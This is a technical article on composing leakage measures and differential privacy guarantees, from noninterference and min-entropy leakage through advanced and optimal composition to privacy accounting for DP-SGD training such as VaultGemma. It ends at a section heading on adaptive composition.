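# How leakage bounds and differential privacy guarantees add up when systems are combined

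## Noninterference, leakage measures and the ways systems are combined

Information flow security studies what a system's visible behaviour reveals about its secret data. The system may be a program with a confidential input, a voting protocol, or a smart card whose power consumption varies with the key it stores. The oldest formal requirement discussed here, noninterference, forbids the secret from having any effect on what an observer sees. Two later theories allow an effect and quantify it. Quantitative information flow measures how much an output helps an adversary learn or guess a secret. Differential privacy, which comes from the study of statistical databases, bounds how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

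Real systems usually release more than one output. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and so regularly receives counts of how many employees are having prenatal care. If the count goes up on the day a new employee joins, the employer learns something about her, even though each count seems harmless on its own. A composition theorem combines the leakage bounds or privacy guarantees for separate releases or components into one for the whole. Whether their sum is a valid bound depends on the measure and on how the parts are combined.

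### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference as a requirement about groups of users on a shared computer. A first group, using certain commands, does not interfere with a second if nothing it does with those commands changes what the second group sees. The formal version treats the computer as a state machine: a set of states, a rule for how each user's commands change the state, and a rule for what each user sees in each state. Take any sequence w of commands, delete every command that came from group G, and call what remains purge(w). Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every w,

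output to u after w = output to u after purge(w).

The word "purge" comes from Rushby (1992). *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* restates noninterference in terms of an experiment. In a secure system, an observer who submits an action can never tell from the result whether the other party did anything at all.

For a program with one secret input and one public output, the simpler requirement is that changing the secret does not change what an observer can see. A deterministic program meets it only if its output is the same for every value of the secret.

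Few useful programs can satisfy noninterference. Suppose an adversary enters 4071 into a door lock, which opens if that is its secret four-digit PIN and otherwise refuses. The output depends on the secret, so the lock violates noninterference, even though the adversary learns only that one of 10,000 possible PINs is incorrect from a wrong guess. Smith's 2009 paper *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* motivates a quantitative theory with the password check and with elections, which must hide individual votes but publish a tally that depends on them. Noninterference is all-or-nothing, so the lock and a program that prints the PIN on the screen both fail.

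A policy can make exceptions for particular routes. In Rushby's example of an encryption controller, information may pass from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption device and a bypass for message headers. This policy restricts where information flows but not how much. Rushby treats the behaviour of the encryption device and the bypass as a separate problem. Goguen and Meseguer likewise set aside the question of what users can infer from information they may legitimately see. Some versions of noninterference can hold for each of two systems but fail once the two are connected.

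### Channels, priors and the best single guess

Measuring how much a system leaks requires a probabilistic description of the system. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each observable output for each value of the secret. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x, so each row sums to 1. If the program is deterministic, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

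Randomised response, a technique for asking people embarrassing questions, is a very small channel. The respondent's secret is one bit, yes or no. She tosses a coin. On tails she answers truthfully, and on heads she tosses again and answers according to the second toss. Her report is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

| Secret | Probability of reporting "yes" | Probability of reporting "no" |
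|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The prior, π, records what the adversary believes beforehand: π(x) is the probability that the adversary assigns to the value x before observing anything. Smith builds a measure from the adversary's best single guess. Before any observation, that guess is right with probability

V(π) = maxₓ π(x),

which Smith calls the vulnerability of the secret. After an observation the adversary guesses whichever secret is now most probable, and the average chance of success over all outputs is

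V(π, C) = Σᵧ maxₓ π(x) · C(x, y).

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises vulnerability:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(π, C) / V(π) ).

The name comes from the min-entropy of a secret, −log₂ V, because the leakage equals the amount by which min-entropy falls. The leakage depends on the prior. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) call the largest leakage over all priors min-capacity.

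For randomised response with a prior of 1/2 on each answer, the adversary's best guess is right with probability 1/2 before the report. After the report, the best guess is the reported answer, which is right with probability 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/4. Vulnerability rises by a factor of 1.5, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits.

Smith also proves that when the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The door lock has two outputs, so it leaks 1 bit, even though it nearly always refuses. This means the adversary's chance of guessing the PIN doubles, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

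### Smith's case against Shannon entropy

When Smith wrote, most researchers in the area measured leakage with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty in information theory:

H(X) = Σₓ π(x) · log₂ ( 1 / π(x) ).

They took the leakage to be the mutual information between the secret X and the output Y, which is the average reduction in Shannon uncertainty about the secret:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

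Here H(X | Y) is the adversary's average remaining uncertainty after seeing the output. For one run of randomised response with an even prior, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.811 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.189 bits.

Smith argues that this number is a poor guide to the threat. An adversary who wants to break into an account cares about the chance of guessing the password, and a secret can have very high Shannon entropy even when one of its values is quite likely. He illustrates this with two programs that both take a secret of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. If k = 8, the secret has 64 bits.

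- Program A outputs the whole secret if the secret is a multiple of 8. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
- Program B always outputs the last k + 1 bits of the secret, which is 9 bits when k = 8.

The mutual information is about k + 0.169 bits for program A and k + 1 bits for program B, or 8.169 and 9 bits when k = 8, so program B is slightly worse by this measure. But program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, so an adversary with a single guess succeeds with probability at least 1/8. Program B leaves 55 bits unknown, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵. By min-entropy leakage, program A is worse, leaking roughly 61 bits compared with 9 for program B.

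Fano's inequality is the classic tool for converting the remaining Shannon uncertainty about a secret into a lower bound on the probability that a single guess fails. Smith finds this bound very weak in many cases. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a random 32-bit secret, the bound is 0.8125, but the true probability of failure is about 0.9999999925. No one can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it is nearly exact for program A, where the bound approaches 7/8 as the secret gets longer and the guess fails about 7/8 of the time.

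This argument is convincing for an adversary with one guess. It is less clear that one number can serve for other threats, and Smith does not claim that it can. He compares program A with a third program, which always reveals everything except the last 3 bits of the secret and has almost the same min-entropy leakage. An adversary with several guesses would do better against the third program, since eight guesses are always enough. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A may be more dangerous, because the adversary knows when it has revealed the secret and can guess only then. Later work handles such cases with a gain function, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of guess and true secret. Kawamoto and colleagues work in this more general setting, in which min-entropy leakage is the case where a correct guess scores 1 and any other guess scores 0.

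### Differential privacy

Differential privacy starts from a different worry, that a person may suffer from having her data in a database. It compares neighbouring datasets, that is, datasets that differ in one person's data. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

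No prior appears in the definition. The guarantee holds whatever the adversary believed beforehand. With δ = 0, it limits the privacy loss of every output y, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that output's probabilities under the two datasets:

privacy loss = ln ( P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] ).

In randomised response the dataset is one person's bit, so the two neighbouring datasets are "yes" and "no". A report of "yes" has probability 3/4 if the bit is "yes" and 1/4 if it is "no". The ratio is 3, and by symmetry the same holds for a report of "no". Randomised response therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.099, and δ = 0.

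The allowance δ covers rare outputs for which the ratio is very large. Steinke describes it as a failure probability and suggests values of 10⁻⁶ or less, with ε around 1. He rejects the average privacy loss as a measure, for a reason close to Smith's. Averages are not sensitive enough to bad events of low probability, so a limit low enough to exclude bad algorithms would exclude good ones too. Pure ε-differential privacy is too sensitive to such events, since a single extremely unlikely output can determine ε for the whole algorithm.

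One run of randomised response now has three different figures attached to it.

| Measure | What it captures | One run, even prior |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest ratio between output probabilities | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 |
| Min-entropy leakage | Rise in the chance of a correct guess | 0.585 bits |
| Mutual information | Average fall in Shannon uncertainty | 0.189 bits |

The figures are consistent because they measure different quantities. (The first uses natural logarithms; in base 2 it would be about 1.585.) But a budget set in one measure has little meaning in another without a conversion.

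### Where the measures meet noninterference

The different measures all give zero leakage for the same systems. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, presents noninterference as the special case of the quantitative approach in which nothing leaks. For a randomised system, noninterference means that outputs may vary between runs, but their distribution does not depend on the secret. All the rows of the channel are therefore identical.

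A channel C has zero min-entropy leakage under every prior exactly when its rows are identical. If the rows are identical, the output doesn't help in choosing between secrets, so vulnerability doesn't change. The converse follows from considering any two secrets x and x′, each with a prior of 1/2. Vulnerability is 1/2 before the observation, and afterward it is half the sum, over all outputs y, of the larger of C(x, y) and C(x′, y). Each row sums to 1, so the sum of the larger entries exceeds 1 unless the two rows are equal. Zero leakage under this prior therefore requires equal rows, and the same argument applies to every pair of secrets.

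Zero min-entropy leakage under one prior is a weaker condition than noninterference, which requires zero leakage under every prior. If the adversary is already 90% sure that the respondent's answer is yes, a report of "no" makes "yes" less likely, but "yes" remains the best guess whatever the respondent reports, and that guess is still right 90% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, even though the report depends on the secret and the mutual information between them is about 0.07 bits.

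If ε = δ = 0 and every pair of secrets x and x′ counts as neighbours, differential privacy requires P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ P[M(x′) ∈ S] for every set S. Exchanging x and x′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two probabilities are equal for every pair, and the output distribution again does not depend on the secret. When ε or δ is positive, the choice of neighbours matters much more. Differential privacy in its usual form limits the effect of one person's data, but a published average can still reveal a lot about the population.

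### Three forms of composition

The leakage of each component does not determine how much the components leak together. Smith noticed this problem in his own measure. Suppose an adversary can test whether a secret number equals some chosen value, or whether it is at most some chosen value. A well-chosen test of either kind splits the possible secrets into two groups, so it leaks 1 bit when all secrets are equally likely. Ten equality tests can separate at most 11 cases, so they leak at most about 3.5 bits. Ten comparisons that each halve the remaining range can separate 1,024 cases, which is 10 bits of leakage.

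The way components are connected matters as well as what each one does. Three arrangements cover most of what follows, and randomised response can illustrate each. In the table, C₁ and C₂ are the component channels.

| Form | Example | What the observer sees | Probability of what the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-input composition | One respondent answers the same question twice, with fresh coin tosses | Both outputs, about one secret x | C₁(x, y₁) · C₂(x, y₂) |
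| Distinct-input composition | Two respondents each answer once about themselves | Both outputs, about secrets x₁ and x₂ | C₁(x₁, y₁) · C₂(x₂, y₂) |
| Cascade | A clerk applies randomised response again to the respondent's report | Only the last output, z | Σᵧ C₁(x, y) · C₂(y, z) |

For the products in the first two rows, Kawamoto and colleagues assume that, once the inputs are fixed, the outcome of one channel does not influence the outcome of the other. The secrets may still be correlated, for example if the two respondents are married to each other. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of Crowds, a protocol in which users hide who sent a message by passing it among themselves at random. Repeated runs by the same sender are a shared-input composition, and runs by different senders are a distinct-input composition.

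The vocabulary can mislead anyone who reads across fields. In differential privacy, "sequential composition" means shared-input composition, in which the observer sees several releases about the same people. In writing on AI agents, a "sequential" system is usually a cascade, in which one agent's output is the next agent's input. Privacy losses can accumulate over visible releases, whereas a true cascade leaks no more than its first stage. Kawamoto and colleagues call the first two forms "parallel", and note that the term does not refer to timing.

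Two facts about mutual information explain much of this difference. The chain rule applies when the observer sees two outputs:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

The total leakage from any two outputs is what the first reveals, plus what the second adds for someone who has already seen the first. Adding the two separate leakages instead ignores what the observer already knows. Kawamoto and colleagues show that this simple sum is a safe upper bound in a shared-input composition that meets the independence condition, where it overstates the total by exactly the mutual information between the two outputs. Without that condition, the second output can add more than its own separate leakage, so the simple sum can understate the total.

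The data-processing inequality applies to cascades. If Z comes from Y without any further access to the secret, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing an output cannot reveal more about a secret than the output already contains. For every prior, this holds for min-entropy leakage, as Kawamoto and colleagues report from earlier work, and for leakage under any gain function. Similarly, any later computation that uses only the output of an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm satisfies the same guarantee.

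In the clerk's case, the final report is true if both stages preserve the bit or both flip it, which has probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. The privacy parameter ε falls from ln 3 to ln(5/3), about 0.511. With an even prior, min-entropy leakage falls from 0.585 to 0.322 bits, and mutual information from 0.189 to 0.046 bits. These figures assume that the clerk sees only the first report and that the observer never sees it. If the clerk also has the respondent's file, or the first report appears in a log that the observer can read, the system is no longer a cascade and the inequality does not limit the total leakage to that of the first report.

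## How privacy loss adds up over a series of releases

The simplest rule for combining differential privacy guarantees is to add the values of ε. If k algorithms each satisfy ε-differential privacy and use independent randomness, then publishing all k outputs about the same people satisfies kε-differential privacy. This rule, called basic composition, usually overstates the privacy loss over a long series of releases, and later theorems give tighter bounds.

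### Basic composition

The proof multiplies likelihood ratios. Take two neighbouring datasets x and x′ and any series of outputs y₁, …, yₖ. Since the algorithms M₁, …, Mₖ use independent randomness, the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities. Therefore

P[series | x] / P[series | x′] = Πⱼ ( P[Mⱼ(x) = yⱼ] / P[Mⱼ(x′) = yⱼ] ) ≤ e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε).

Each factor is at most e^ε because each algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy. If the parameters differ, the same argument gives a total of ε₁ + … + εₖ. The δ values also add up, so k algorithms that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy.

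In randomised response, the total privacy loss can equal the sum of the losses from each run. Suppose the respondent answers the same question k times, with fresh coin tosses each time. The probability of k reports of "yes" is (3/4)ᵏ if her secret is "yes" and (1/4)ᵏ if it is "no". The ratio is 3ᵏ, so the privacy loss is k ln 3, which is k times the loss from one run. No smaller ε is valid for the whole series unless δ is above zero. Steinke shows the same for numerical queries with Laplace noise, a sharply peaked random error commonly used to achieve ε-differential privacy. In his example, the loss reaches the sum when all k noise terms are positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

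Most series of outputs reveal less than this. If the respondent's secret is "yes", each report of "yes" adds ln 3 to the privacy loss and each report of "no" subtracts ln 3. If T of the k reports are "yes", the total loss is (2T − k) ln 3. For ten runs, the average loss is 5.49, and the maximum is 10.99, which occurs with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

### Advanced composition

Treating the privacy loss as a random variable gives better bounds. Let Z be the privacy loss of an algorithm's output on dataset x, compared with a neighbour x′. If the algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy, Z always lies between −ε and ε. For k algorithms with independent randomness, the total loss is Z₁ + … + Zₖ, where the terms are independent random variables. Basic composition bounds this sum by assuming that every term takes its largest value at once.

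The average of Z is much smaller than ε when ε is small. Steinke derives this from the fact that the average of e^(−Z) is exactly 1. To see why, write P and Q for the output distributions on x and x′. Then e^(−Z) = Q(y)/P(y), and its average under P is

Σᵧ P(y) · Q(y)/P(y) = Σᵧ Q(y) = 1.

The loss therefore cannot be positive for every output. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, says that if Z lies between −ε and ε, then for every t

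E[e^(tZ)] ≤ exp( t·E[Z] + t²ε²/2 ).

Setting t = −1 gives 1 ≤ exp(−E[Z] + ε²/2), so E[Z] ≤ ε²/2. The variance of Z is at most ε². After k releases, the total loss has a mean of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k.

For 100 releases with ε = 0.1, the total privacy loss has a mean of at most 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 1, while the plain sum is 10. Under randomised response with ε = 0.1, where each report is true about 52.5% of the time, the loss reaches 10 only if all 100 reports are true, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. A guarantee that allows δ = 10⁻⁶ does not need to cover such an event.

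Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this reasoning into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. For any δ′ above zero, k algorithms that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy, where

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The theorem also covers queries that an analyst chooses after seeing earlier answers. The square-root term allows for fluctuations in the privacy loss, and the other term is an upper bound on its mean. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the terms are about 5.26 and 1.05, so ε′ is about 6.3, compared with 10 from the plain sum.

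With k = 10 and ε = 1, the plain sum is again 10, but the advanced formula gives about 34. Both bounds are valid, so anyone doing the accounting can use the smaller one. The advanced formula gives a larger bound here for two reasons. At this δ′, its square-root term alone exceeds kε whenever k is 27 or less. Its term for the mean alone exceeds kε whenever e^ε − 1 is greater than 1, which happens when ε is above ln 2 (about 0.69), however long the series. The formula therefore never improves on the sum for the running example, where ε is 1.099.

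Steinke proves a tighter version, which replaces the term for the mean with ½kε². It gives about 5.8 for the 100 releases and about 21.6 for the ten. For repeated randomised response with ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this version does eventually give a smaller bound than the plain sum, but only from the 137th run.

Tighter composition bounds let a designer add less noise for the same total guarantee. Suppose an agency wants to answer 1,000 counting queries, each of which one person can change by at most 1, with a total guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If it uses Laplace noise and basic composition, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 1,414. If it uses Gaussian noise and Steinke's analysis, a standard deviation of about 170 is enough. In general, the noise needed for a fixed total guarantee grows in proportion to the number of queries, k, under basic composition, but only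 to √k under advanced composition.

### The optimal bound

Advanced composition gives an upper bound on the total privacy loss, but the worst possible loss may be lower. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact worst case for k algorithms with the same ε and δ. It is a form of randomised response.

The case ε = ln 3 with δ = 0 shows why. Let P and Q be the output distributions of any such algorithm on two neighbouring datasets. Neither distribution gives an output more than three times the probability that the other does, so

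A = (3P − Q)/2 and B = (3Q − P)/2

have no negative entries, and each sums to 1. They are therefore probability distributions in their own right, and simple algebra gives

P = ¾A + ¼B and Q = ¼A + ¾B.

Suppose someone holds only the report from one run of randomised response. She draws a value from A if the report is "yes" and from B if it is "no". Her value has distribution P if the secret is "yes" and Q if it is "no", so she has reproduced the original algorithm. Since processing an output cannot add information about the secret, the algorithm reveals no more than randomised response. Similarly, k such algorithms reveal no more than k runs of randomised response. When δ is above zero, the worst case also reveals the secret outright with probability δ.

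Calculating the optimal bound then means counting the true reports among k runs. With δ = 0 for each algorithm and a total allowance of δₜ, the smallest valid ε′ is the smallest value for which

Σₗ C(k, l) · max( e^(lε) − e^(ε′ + (k−l)ε), 0 ) / (1 + e^ε)ᵏ ≤ δₜ.

Here l is the number of true reports, from 0 to k, and C(k, l) is the number of ways to choose which l reports are true. The table compares this bound with the others for the two earlier series.

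| Rule, with a total δ of 10⁻⁶ | k = 100, ε = 0.1 | k = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 10 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 formula | 6.31 | 33.8 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 5.76 | 21.6 |
| Optimal composition | 4.77 | 9.99998 |

The last entry shows that the bound for the series of ten could hardly be reduced. With ε = 1, all ten reports are true about 4.4% of the time, so an allowance of one in a million is too small to exclude this worst outcome. For the series of 100, the optimal bound is about a quarter lower than the one from the 2010 formula. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2016) report reductions of 30–40% relative to that formula in their numerical comparisons, and note that growth of about √k is unavoidable even for randomised response.

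Murtagh and Vadhan also extend the theorem to algorithms with different parameters. Counting the true reports is then no longer enough, because a true report from one algorithm may be stronger evidence than one from another. The exact formula has a term for every subset of the k algorithms, or about 10³⁰ terms for 100 algorithms. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the optimum is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. This is true even if every δ is zero and the ε values add up to a small constant.

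The difficulty is mostly theoretical, because Murtagh and Vadhan give an algorithm that approximates the optimum to any desired precision, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of releases and the precision. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they publish from a dataset.

### Keeping the whole curve

The optimal composition theorem gives the tightest possible bound for someone who knows only ε and δ for each release. A designer usually knows the algorithms too, and can use them to get a much better bound.

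Most algorithms satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for many pairs of values at once. If a designer accepts a larger ε, the corresponding δ falls. For each ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value, over neighbouring datasets, of

δ(ε) = E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z)) ],

where Z is again the privacy loss. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, use the name privacy profile for such a curve. Reporting one pair (ε, δ) keeps a single point on the curve and discards the rest.

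Suppose there are 100 releases, each with a sensitivity of 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. (Sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the true answer.) A designer might first convert each release to a pair (ε, δ), with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁹ so that the 100 values of δ add up to half of a total δ of 10⁻⁶. Each release then has an ε of about 0.51, and Steinke's version of advanced composition gives a total ε of about 40. An exact analysis of the same releases gives about 4.9.

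The survey *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Das and Mishra, 2024) describes a penalty of roughly √(ln(1/δ)) at each step of composition. The result can also depend on how the designer groups the releases before adding up their privacy losses. Later accounting methods avoid this by composing a fuller description of the privacy loss and converting to (ε, δ) only at the end.

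**Zero-concentrated differential privacy.** The method in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) compares the privacy loss with a Gaussian random variable. In Steinke's presentation, an algorithm satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

The right-hand side is the value for a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For independent releases, the average of e^(t(Z₁ + Z₂)) is the product of the averages of e^(tZ₁) and e^(tZ₂), so the values of ρ add.

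We use this exponential condition instead of a direct Gaussian approximation to the total loss because, as Steinke explains, the usual central limit theorem is too imprecise. Its error is of order 1/√k, or around 1% for 10,000 releases, and would add directly to δ. The exponential condition is one-sided but has no such error.

Converting to (ε, δ) at the end takes one more step. The probability that Z exceeds ε is at most E[e^(t(Z−ε))] for any positive t, and choosing the best t gives δ ≤ exp(−(ε − ρ)²/4ρ). Solving for ε gives

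ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The privacy loss of a Gaussian release with sensitivity Δ and standard deviation σ is Gaussian, with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Each of the 100 releases has ρ = 1/200, so the total ρ is 0.5. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion gives ε = 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 13.8), or about 5.8.

**Exact Gaussian accounting.** That last conversion is slightly wasteful. For Gaussian noise there is an exact formula:

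δ = Φ̄( (ε − ρ)/√(2ρ) ) − e^ε · Φ̄( (ε + ρ)/√(2ρ) ),

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives ε of about 4.9, so the conversion added nearly one unit of ε to the bound without any change in the system.

**Rényi differential privacy.** Mironov's 2017 definition is more flexible than a single number ρ. For each order α above 1, it sets a separate bound on

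( 1/(α − 1) ) · ln E[e^((α−1)Z)].

Bounds at the same order add up over releases. After the last release, the designer converts the total at each order to an (ε, δ) guarantee and keeps the best one. Zero-concentrated differential privacy is the special case in which the bound at every order α is αρ. Having a separate bound at each order is useful when the privacy loss is not close to Gaussian and no single ρ describes it well.

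Another approach, **Gaussian differential privacy**, describes privacy through the errors of an adversary who tries to decide whether the dataset was x or x′. A trade-off function gives the smallest possible false negative rate for each false positive rate a. Pure guessing gives 1 − a. The Gaussian trade-off function with parameter μ is the one for telling apart two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and μ (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*). Each of the 100 releases has μ = Δ/σ = 0.1. The squares of these parameters add up, so the whole series has μ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1.

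The curve can guarantee a much higher error rate for an adversary than a single point on it does. For the 100 releases, which together have μ = 1, an adversary who accepts a false positive rate of 5% must have a false negative rate of at least 74%. If a reader knows only that the same series satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.9 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error bounds of Kairouz and colleagues guarantee only that the false negative rate is at least 0.7%.

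**Numerical privacy-loss distributions.** A computer can also work with the distribution of Z directly. It divides the possible values of the loss into a fine grid and combines the distributions of successive releases by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent random variables. It can then calculate δ for any chosen ε. This method handles series that mix different kinds of noise, and the answer remains a valid upper bound if the program always rounds losses upward. The designer still needs a worst-case distribution for each release, and the bound may be wrong if that distribution describes a different algorithm from the one that runs.

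### Training a model as a long series of releases

Training a machine-learning model privately can involve many thousands of releases. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it

- draws a random batch of training examples;
- computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction in which to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example;
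- scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example can have more than a limited effect;
- adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and updates the model.

The number σ is the noise multiplier. Every step releases information about the same training data, and its gradients depend on the model that earlier steps produced. The standard analysis assumes that the adversary sees every noisy update. The final model is computed from those updates, so the same guarantee applies to someone who sees only that model, though it may overstate what that person can learn.

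The random choice of batch is essential. If each person's data enters a release with probability p, and the adversary does not know whose data did, a guarantee of (ε, δ) improves to

ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ,

a theorem of Steinke's that *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) restates with a simpler proof. Suppose a survey runs randomised response on a respondent's real answer with probability 1%, and otherwise runs it on a dummy answer of "no". If her secret is "yes", the probability of a report of "yes" is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.255. If her secret is "no", it is 0.25. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.02, so ε falls from 1.099 to about 0.02. If the adversary finds out that the survey used her real answer, the ratio is 3 again.

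*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from scratch. Training took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The noise multiplier was about 0.614. The paper reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, calculated using a numerical privacy-loss distribution.

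A rough calculation shows how much of this guarantee comes from random sampling. If the 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and enters about four batches over the whole run. Each use of a sequence at this noise level adds about 1.32 to ρ. If every sequence were used in every step, the total ρ would be over 130,000 and the guarantee would be worthless. If each sequence were used in exactly four steps and the adversary knew which ones, the zero-concentrated conversion would give ε of about 27. Keeping the batches random and secret accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the guarantee's ε of 2.

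The guarantee covers a single sequence rather than a person or a document. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate units, that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and that a long document may extend over several sequences. Das and Mishra give a general rule for groups that multiplies ε by the number of units and increases δ much faster. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the rule gives ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. These are upper bounds and may be loose, but they are a much weaker guarantee than the headline figures.

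Some empirical evidence supports the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy showed some. Training with differential privacy considerably reduced performance, however. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size.

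### When the analysed sampling is not the sampling used

The privacy accounting for a training run is valid only for the sampling scheme it assumes. Most analyses assume Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. But according to van Dijk and Ertan, deployed implementations of DP-SGD usually shuffle the dataset once per pass and cut it into batches of equal size. Each example then appears exactly once per pass, so the batches are not independent, and a value of ε calculated for Poisson sampling does not automatically apply to training with shuffled batches.

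The difference matters most when there is little noise. Suppose one pass has M batches, and an adversary can subtract everything except the noise and the contribution of one target example. After rescaling, the adversary sees M random numbers, which are all standard normal unless the example was in the data, in which case exactly one has its mean shifted by 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal numbers is typically about √(2 ln M), so a shift greater than this tends to stand out. This suggests a threshold at σ = 1/√(2 ln M), and van Dijk and Ertan cite a proof that the guarantee is far from ideal when there is less noise than this. For a million batches, the threshold is about 0.19.

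Van Dijk and Ertan's positive results concern random allocation, in which each example independently goes to one of the M batches. Random allocation is easier to analyse than shuffling, and researchers often use it as a stand-in. However, van Dijk and Ertan give a counterexample showing that their worst-case argument does not carry over to shuffling. Their theorem can apply only if σ is at least √(3/ln M), or about 0.47 for a million batches. They show that with σ = 1, about 1.14 million batches and 11.4 million training examples, one pass keeps the trade-off function within 0.01 of pure guessing.

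This guarantee, which Van Dijk and Ertan call meaningful, is weaker than it may appear. It is equivalent to ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, so an algorithm that published each person's record with probability 1% would also satisfy it. Composition over several passes is also less settled than for Poisson sampling. Van Dijk and Ertan's concrete bound on the distance from pure guessing grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. They prove a square-root rate as M goes to infinity, but don't yet have explicit error terms for a real training run.

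Poisson sampling does not fully avoid the problem of low noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) finds that its worst-case limits for shuffling also apply to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors. The more specific danger with shuffling is that the reported ε may be too low for the algorithm that actually ran. Van Dijk and Ertan note that earlier numerical work by Chua and colleagues found substantial privacy loss under shuffling when σ was small.

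Auditing offers a partial check. An auditor plants unusual examples, known as canaries, in the training data and tries to detect their influence, which gives an estimated lower bound on ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proposes a defence against such tests and compares the estimates with and without it on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. The defence changed the estimates under both Poisson sampling and shuffling, which is evidence that it does not depend on one sampling scheme. These results cannot establish that a Poisson-based ε is valid for shuffled training, because a stronger attack might find more leakage.

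The VaultGemma team dealt with the mismatch by changing the implementation. They used truncated Poisson sampling, which draws each batch at random as the theory requires, then pads it if it is too small and cuts it if it is too large. Their accounting method was designed for this scheme. Padding made up less than 2% of the batch, and they report data throughput comparable to a standard pipeline's. The sampling scheme that the proof assumes therefore seems to add little overhead, at least for very large batches.

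## Adaptive queries and privacy budgets

An analyst who queries a private database usually reads one answer before deciding what to ask next. If the first answer shows a high rate of diabetes in one county, the next question will probably be about that county. The composition bounds in the previous section still hold for such an analyst if the number of queries and their privacy parameters are fixed in advance. Many analysts want to choose these as they go too, so a rule for enforcing a privacy budget has to allow for that.

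### The adaptive composition game

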